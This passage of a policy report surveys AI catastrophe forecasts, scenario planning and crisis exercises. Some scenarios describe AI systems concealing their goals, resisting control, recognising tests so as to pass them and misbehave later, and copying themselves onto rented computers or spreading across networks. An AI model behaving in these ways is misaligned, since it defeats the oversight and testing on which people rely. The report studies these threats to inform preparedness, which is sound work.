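Another large exercise was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons before revising their answers. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or institutions.

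If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe by late 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, their average was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues give this average a 95% interval of 16.9 to 26.4%, which reflects only uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts. The experts could all be wrong by much more. With practical safeguards, they put only five risks above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

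### Why the figures can't be compared

| Exercise | Harm | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022: AI specialists | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion lost, for example | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

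One person could consistently believe in a 15% chance of a $100 billion loss by 2030, a 10% chance that humanity someday loses power permanently, and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Comparing a median with a mean can also cause confusion. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, their median is 1% and their mean is 9.9%.

The thresholds in the Delphi study also differ greatly from one another. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the threshold of a million deaths amounts to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. A headline about catastrophe could therefore refer to an expensive computer failure that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

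Readers also cannot combine the estimates for the 24 risks into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent, and overlapping risks are not. Saeri and colleagues call their figures a summary of expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies".

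Small changes in wording can affect estimates as much as the choice of experts. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts got a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, and many answers lay close to the line between 5% and 10%, which may explain the reversal. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, asking for odds instead of percentages changed the answers by six orders of magnitude.

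Estimates also depend on who is asked. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question and got a mean answer of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the AI Impacts result mainly to the kind of people who attend such an event, changes in the question, and two more years of progress in AI.

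Some experts refuse to give a number. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put the probability at 60 to 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said that too little was known for any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The third answer is closest to declaring deep uncertainty, but a survey that reports only the median of the numbers it received leaves that answer out.

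Collecting more answers helps little if they all draw on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers using the AI Impacts question. The models' typical answer matched the median of the latest human survey. But developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include articles about these surveys, so the 241 answers are far from independent.

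### Multiplying six premises

An analyst can also divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He considered the years up to 2070 and used six premises:

- people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI that makes and carries out plans using a good understanding of the world
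- they will have strong reasons to build it
- systems that do not seek power against their makers' wishes will be much harder to build than attractive systems that do
- some of the harmful systems will seek power and cause great damage
- this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true. These probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

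Modest uncertainty about each premise produces a very wide range of results. If all six premises have a probability of 0.4, the product is 0.4^6, or 0.4%, but if they all have a probability of 0.9, it is 53%. Two people who differ by no more than 0.5 on any premise can therefore disagree 130-fold about the danger.

The product reaches the ends of this range only if all six probabilities are low or all six are high. If each is drawn uniformly and independently from between 0.4 and 0.9, the product falls between about 2.5% and 16% nine times in ten. But a person's six estimates are probably correlated, because someone who expects AI systems to be hard to control is also likely to expect them to do damage and to be hard to stop.

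Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that a single average hides this spread. Suppose the right probability for each of six premises is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. The average product is 2.8%, but the middle case, with three premises at each value, gives 0.6%. The product is below its own average in 89% of cases, because a few high-probability combinations pull the average up. Bates's best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true figure is more likely than not to be below 3%.

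A government that minimises expected harm would still use the average, since the dangerous combinations are the ones it most needs to guard against. The spread helps it decide whether to fund research first. If a study could show which of the six premises deserve a probability of 0.9, the government could spend heavily in the few dangerous cases and little in the others.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only one route to disaster, AI that seeks power. Terrorists who used AI to design a virus would not need such an AI, so an estimate of all AI catastrophes would have to include such attacks as well.

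### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts, but not to the forecasts as research or as an aid to companies' own planning. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may reject its reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes those people an explanation they can examine. They look for three things that could support a forecaster's number and find none of them.

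Forecasters can estimate a probability from a reference class, a set of similar past events. A motor insurer uses its accident records, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used a different set. People who forecast human extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They can't learn from any of these whether people can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

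A tested theory could make up for the lack of past AI catastrophes. Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the system is purely physical. No comparable law connects computing power to a loss of human control over AI.

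The last possible reason to trust these estimates is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction, and they show that a track record could not reveal whether a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with a rival who is equally good except that the rival never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. If the two forecast different sets of events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score under a standard scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, which is still many more than any tournament asks.

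They also suspect the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of their range. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most forecasters share.

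Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientists have to be able to prove or disprove a claim, and that no one can do this with a prediction of extinction until it is too late.

The argument about reference classes is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. The Antarctic specialists in Bamber and colleagues' study also had no past collapse to count, though they had physics and a geological record. The disagreement among forecasters is stronger evidence against the AI figures. A specialist at the upper quartile in the 2022 tournament gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile, and months of discussion hardly changed this. People reasoning from shared evidence would likely move closer together.

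### Replies, and the forecasts that came due

One reply, which the Bayesian also gave the sea wall council, is that a government without a probability estimate still acts as though it had one. A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, added that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can confidently call restrictions on AI unnecessary either.

The reader was also willing to accept the essay's recommendation that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Suiting a range of estimates makes a plan robust, but the second condition is much less neutral than it sounds. A costly measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe cannot do good on balance if the risk is negligible, so a government applying this condition would reject it, just as if it had set the probability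 at zero.

A break-even calculation shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth.

| Cost of the measure | Worth paying if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 10% |

Two groups with medians of 3% and 0.38%, like those in the tournament, would both pay for the first measure and refuse the third, and would disagree only about the second. A government could therefore adopt many cheap precautions without deciding which group to believe, though it would still have to estimate how much each precaution reduces the danger.

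A different reply is that people can score short-range forecasts even if they can't score a forecast of extinction. Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress can now be scored. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more.

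This is some reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI. But an average taken only over events that happened would also make a forecaster who gave everything a high probability look accurate. The specialists' better figure on progress also does not show that 3% is a better estimate of extinction than 0.38%, because a person can be right that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong that it will kill anyone.

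The institute now asks more questions that it can score soon. Several concern METR, a research organisation that tracks the longest software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from specialists, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements.

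New evidence will do little to settle disagreements if people interpret it in opposite ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that government restrictions would soon follow. Others thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

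### Forecasting the date

People who expect a catastrophe from very capable AI also need some idea of when such AI will arrive. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. For their forecast, they extended METR's trend in task length until it reached the level they thought an AI would need to outperform the best human programmers. In some of their simulations, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before.

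That assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for n doublings is

T(n) = d × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

The table compares this curve with one whose doubling time stays at six months.

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 4.9 years |

On the accelerating curve, AI can complete tasks of any length within five years. The starting point hardly matters. An AI that begins with tasks a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings, but reaches that point only about 14 months later.

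A critic who writes as titotal argued in 2025 that the curve made an early date almost inevitable and had little support from theory or past data. The result is also sensitive to the rate of speedup. If each doubling were 5% faster than the last instead of 10%, the limit would be ten years instead of five. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values, but the simulations did not test an assumption that most of them shared.

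The group published a new model in December 2025. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that METR's task lengths double every 4 to 4.5 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the half-month difference moves the date of the tenth doubling by five months, much less than the choice of curve can move it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This forecast and the one in *AI 2027* are about different events, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could become the world's best programmer without meeting that definition, because it could still be a poor lawyer.

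The 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which the panel would think AGI more likely than not is after 2050.

The institute actually asked whether most panel members would agree that AGI existed. It had previously misreported the result of a similar question, presenting it as the probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 when its experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after criticism from readers, including titotal.

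Changing the question can move the forecast date by decades within one survey. In AI Impacts' latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance by 2098 that every occupation would be automated, as Portfolio notes. The median date for the task question also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

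A planner can still use these models to test a timetable. If a safety law takes four years to pass and enforce, an accelerating curve shows that the law might come too late. The models give no reliable probability that the curve is right, but the planner can ask what would have to be ready if it were.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

These estimates all concern dangers that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the larger difficulty with AI is that the list of known dangers may omit some of the worst events. On Walker and colleagues' scale of uncertainty, this is recognised ignorance.

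They take their model from American terrorism insurance. In 2024, the federal programme that supports this insurance asked each insurer to estimate its losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta and scattered radioactive caesium. The programme specified the explosive, the wind and the districts downwind. The losses included damaged property, interrupted business and claims by injured workers.

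Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, repeatedly and with two separate teams. Writers describe possible catastrophes in detail. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, and officials or companies combine the results. As the teams repeat the exercise, they move events from the class nobody has imagined into the class people have imagined but not yet seen.

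The mathematics comes from insurance. In the simplest version, total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Suppose the catastrophes on record happen once in 50 years and cost $50 billion each, for an average of $1 billion a year. A writer then describes an event that the underwriters expect once in 200 years, at a cost of $1 trillion. This adds $5 billion a year, so an insurer using only the historical record would have missed five sixths of the expected loss.

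Keeping the teams apart should help, because people who spend weeks on a story may come to believe it more than they should. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to restrain exaggerated fears. An underwriter who can see every step can ask how likely each one is and who might interrupt it, but can't do this with a bare statement that AI could kill everyone.

The insurance precedent supports asking underwriters to estimate losses, but not probabilities. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off and estimate only the losses. Underwriters have no claims history for estimating how often AI will cause a new kind of disaster, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to that estimate. The writers also can't know how many catastrophes they have still not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't eliminate deep ambiguity,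 and it is still a proposal.

Analysts have more evidence when they model the misuse of AI for a familiar crime. They can estimate the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the share that succeed and the average loss per success. If 50 groups each make two attacks a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $20 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks and triples the success rate, the expected loss rises to $120 million. A company could check the first estimate against records of real attacks and test the assumed effect of AI with experiments.

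Experiments are harder to interpret when the crime is rare and the possible harm enormous. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in 2024, in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the quality of their plans. This result helps to estimate how much the models of the time helped attackers, but not how many groups would try, how many people a successful attack would kill, or how much more a later model would help.

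## Government planning for AI without probabilities

Governments have to make AI policy while they still lack estimates like these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report covers only risks from the most capable systems and leaves wider concerns, such as fairness and privacy, to other bodies, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

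The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. A later edition described the danger as "entrenching" such measures. Expiry dates could partly address this, because a law that lapses after three years unless parliament renews it is less likely to become entrenched than a permanent one. Waiting is harder to make safe, because a sudden leap in AI capabilities might leave no time to respond.

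Some measures also produce the evidence that governments lack. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should actively look for information about AI risks instead of delaying until they have "enough". It notes that scientists predicted damage from global warming and ozone loss before anyone had detected it, and that their predictions led people to look for it. Requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would be one such measure. It places little burden on developers if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives earlier warning if the danger is large.

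Ministries need something to plan for in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. British officials have built scenarios around the same three possibilities.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were both very important and very uncertain: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each factor, the office defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

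The office then compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or self-contradictory. For example, it might have removed a world in which AI had barely improved but ran most of the economy unsupervised. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, updates that set. It adds a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, which was previously part of adoption. AI use can spread without displacing workers, since a hospital might use AI in every department and still employ as many nurses as before. Six factors with two outcomes each would raise the number of combinations to 64, but the office now scores each factor from 1 to 5, which in principle allows 15,625.

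| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Many companies and countries compete, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, many new jobs, shared safety standards |
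| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Heavy job losses, with profits going largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals that resist control |

Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes. It differs from Transformation Economy mainly in what happens to workers, so the new uncertainty helps distinguish the two.

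The office treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope. It says scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, "where outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown". On the scale of Walker and colleagues, that describes recognised ignorance, although five well-described futures are better suited to scenario uncertainty. The office overstates its case when it says that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. By 2030, officials will know whether progress slowed after 2028, as it does in the Slow Burn scenario.

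A better reason for leaving out the likelihoods is that the office does not treat the five scenarios as mutually exclusive. It expects the real future to mix elements of several or to move from one to another, so dividing 100% among them would not make sense.

### One policy in five futures

The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, so officials can add a policy to each one and ask what would change. For example, they could add a law that requires developers to let a national institute test their most capable models before selling them in Britain.

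In Slow Burn, the law works but prevents little, because existing security measures contain most harms. It works best in Augmented Growth, where allied countries share safety standards and can rely on each other's tests. In Open Frontier, it fails because criminals can download a capable model that was never sold in Britain. In Transformation Economy, most systems are safe anyway. The law does nothing for people who have lost their jobs, and American suppliers might respond by keeping their newest models out of the country. In Take-Off, AI systems conceal their goals, so they might pass the tests and misbehave later. Bengio and colleagues report that it has already become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

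Ministers have now learned that the law works only if the leading developers are few and want access to the British market, and if their models cannot detect when they are being tested. In case either condition fails, ministers could also require hospitals and power and water companies to be able to run for two weeks without AI. This would help after a cyberattack in Open Frontier, after a supplier withdrew in Transformation Economy, and if engineers had to switch off a system in Take-Off. In the other two scenarios, these organisations would pay for backups they hardly used. Unemployment would need a separate policy.

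This resembles the method of the Colorado study, but it relies on argument instead of simulation. The river planners had a model that calculated how far Lake Mead would fall under each plan. Officials planning for AI have to judge the results themselves, and two departments could easily disagree about whether a supplier would leave the British market.

Departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, according to the foreword to the new set. The foreword gives no example of a decision that changed as a result, so it is hard to tell whether the scenarios have improved policy or mainly given officials a common vocabulary, which would still have some value.

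### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND, where researchers developed robust decision making, has taken a different approach to AI by asking people to act out a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, without preparation. They usually play senior officials who advise the American president, and they face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, the organisers introduce a new development, and the players must advise the president again.

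In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would regard it as an act of war and want to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, so they wanted a faster way to trace such attacks. This deep uncertainty is about a past event, and investigators may be able to resolve it within days.

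The players also looked for "no-regret" responses they could choose before knowing the culprit. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They used the term more loosely than in Savage's rule, where an action has no regret only if it is the best one available in every case. Isolating a data centre that had not been compromised would be an expensive mistake, though probably one a government could accept.

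*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another simulated crisis, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and then an American company claims to have already reached it. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead and seek an understanding with China. The players all had the same briefing, so the exercise revealed this disagreement but could not settle it.

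Players found it easier to agree in a third scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Surveillance would also help against a natural virus, so a government could justify paying for it without believing that AI will ever design one.

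By autumn 2025, RAND's team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who helped lead some of them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. More runs provide more opinions about what a government would want in a crisis, but little evidence that it would work, because RAND writes the crises and nobody carries out the responses. The opinions also depend on who plays. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials.

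RAND researchers have also proposed a strategy that does not depend on settling the dispute in Two Moonshots. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race to AGI would endanger the United States. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, much as the Thames planners have done with their sites for a barrier.

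The Rideout strategy is less neutral than this aim suggests, because it is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. People who think the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the others want to race, and people who expect AGI to escape control want to slow down. Frelinger and Mueller ask both groups to give up the measure they consider most important. A plan that is acceptable in many futures may still deserve support, but its supporters need to argue that the middle course is survivable in the futures each group fears.

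### Planning the response

Many of these proposals rely on resilience. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and argues that it should be the central goal of policy because leading experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be.

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide for policymakers that takes a similar view. Three researchers wrote the guide with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the OECD's AI policy website published the description in December 2026. The guide recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and preserving the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. For example, a power company might remove AI from controls that work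 well without it, divide its network so that one fault cannot black out a whole region, and revise its rules after each incident. It could do this without estimating how much AI will increase the number of cyberattacks.

Resilience can also pay for itself even if no catastrophe happens. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson sees many possible futures between abundance and extinction in which frequent AI accidents reduce the gains. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI three years before another, and each then gains £100 billion a year from it. The first loses £40 billion a year to accidents and misuse, while the second is better prepared and loses £20 billion. The second country's total net gain overtakes the first's 12 years after the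 first country adopted the technology.

Even so, governments invest little in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, blames slow-moving government and says officials find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes across society. Its article *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to impose harsher and less effective controls.

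The instruction to "be resilient" is also hard to budget for, so *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn it into a list of capabilities. Military planners have long used capability-based planning, asking what they must be able to do across many possible crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down, even if they have no idea how likely the event is.

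Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with Britain's risk register, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza ranked highest from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not prepare for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The national assessment behind the register also excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

Their own method starts with 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they chose scenarios for variety along three dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers five questions:

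- whether the capability meets a need in that crisis
- whether a competent government could use it without special preparation
- whether the response would fail without it
- how effective it would be, from 1 to 3
- how much harm it would do to other people, from 1 to 3.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A capability's no-regret score is the share of scenarios in which it meets a need and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for harm. For the worst-case score, a scenario counts only if it threatens human existence and the capability has no substitute and scores at least 2 for effectiveness.

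In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions scored 4%, while containing models already in use scored 32%, the highest score. Twelve of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation before a crisis.

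If most rules still agree in a larger study, a government could start preparing before deciding how pessimistic to be. That would help a lot, since in the sea wall example the choice of rule determined which wall the town built. But each capability in the pilot had at most two ratings, all from the research team, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. Rating everything would mean judging 1,820 pairings, preferably with several experts for each. They have tried using language models as extra raters, which would save time, but say researchers must first check those ratings against experts' judgements.

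No full DMDU study of AI policy seems to exist yet. Farber suggested in 2022 that regulators use robust decision making for catastrophes such as runaway AI. Four years later, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that testing capabilities across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI". Their pilot draws on the principles of robust decision making but includes no simulations. To repeat the Colorado study for AI, analysts would need a model of how companies, attackers and governments respond to each other's actions, and nobody has a tested one. The pilot also lacks triggers like those in the Thames plan, so it can help a government decide what to prepare but not when to start paying for it.

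### Weights that nobody chose

A busy minister may assume that five scenarios presented without probabilities are equally likely. That would give Take-Off, one of the five, a probability of 20%. The testing law did some good in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, so its supporters could claim a 40% chance of success. Adding a second scenario with very rapid progress would change both figures.

The office also hints at likelihoods in its key findings. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which makes the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete, seem less likely. A planner might reasonably give that scenario less attention, and the office would then have influenced the plan with a probability that it never stated and does not have to defend.

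Capability scores have the same difficulty, because each score is the share of listed scenarios in which a capability helps. Mengesha and colleagues admit that leaving the scenarios unweighted is "a stance and not neutrality". They cite 15 emergency scenarios that American planners used in the 2000s, 12 of which involved terrorism. On that list, a capability that helps only in terrorist attacks, but in all of them, would score 80%. One that helps in half the attacks and in all three of the other emergencies would score 60%. If planners gave terrorism and other emergencies equal weight, the order would reverse, with the first capability scoring 50% and the second 75%.

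Most of the AI crises in the pilot fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so people who expect slow progress have a reason to distrust the pilot's ranking. Mengesha and colleagues reply that each crisis could occur in at least two of the office's five scenarios. The crises could therefore happen in a slower world, but they may still be rare there. Mengesha and colleagues could answer the sceptics better by publishing separate scores for fast and slow progress, which would show which capabilities are worth having in both.

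### Futures outside the set

The office discarded 27 of its original 32 combinations, and the real future may resemble one of those or something outside all 32. The office also acknowledges a gap in the scenarios it kept. It generally assumed in them that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but law, cost or distrust could keep a very capable AI out of most workplaces.

To be useful, the set of scenarios has to include the conditions under which a plan would fail, but it does not have to include the real future. Britain's pandemic planners, for example, needed one scenario in which people without symptoms spread the disease, not a prediction of COVID-19. Adding more scenarios does not guarantee finding such a condition, as the 12 versions of terrorism show, so it makes sense to choose varied ones, as the office and Mengesha and colleagues both did.

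Capabilities offer some further protection because many do not depend on the details of a crisis. The power to shut down a data centre is useful whether criminals, a foreign state or a rogue AI is using it. But planners derive the list of capabilities from the scenarios they have thought of, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have drawn up a different set.

### Harm that leaves no recovery

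Resilience includes the ability to recover, which is impossible after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Jackson's argument is strongest for accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars, well below a national catastrophe. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for resilience mainly against people misusing AI, where defenders can repair the damage and improve their protection before the next attack.

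Resilience can still help prevent the worst outcome if the disaster develops in stages. An AI system that spreads from one network to another will do less harm if engineers have separated the networks and can disconnect them. In the pilot, the capabilities that only the most extreme scenarios required were all forms of containment, covering computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. A government could build these in advance. However, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and the response might fail if any one of them were missing.

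Many of RAND's players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread as widely as the one in Robot Insurgency. If they are right, a government that fears such an AI has to act before anyone releases it, and probably before there is conclusive evidence that it is dangerous. At that stage, the government depends heavily on the companies that build and test the models, and Bengio and colleagues report that most of the industry's risk management measures are still voluntary.

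## AI developers' safety thresholds and the standard of ruling out danger

The leading AI developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model gains an ability that could help to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both tie action to a trigger, as the Thames plan does, but the trigger is a model's ability instead of the height of the water. Nobody has an instrument that measures how much a model would help a terrorist in the way that a tide gauge measures the height of the water.

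### From an ability to a safeguard

A developer first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and what ability the model would need to do so. A capability threshold is the level of that ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The table lists four of these thresholds in paraphrase.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
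| OpenAI, High in biology | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

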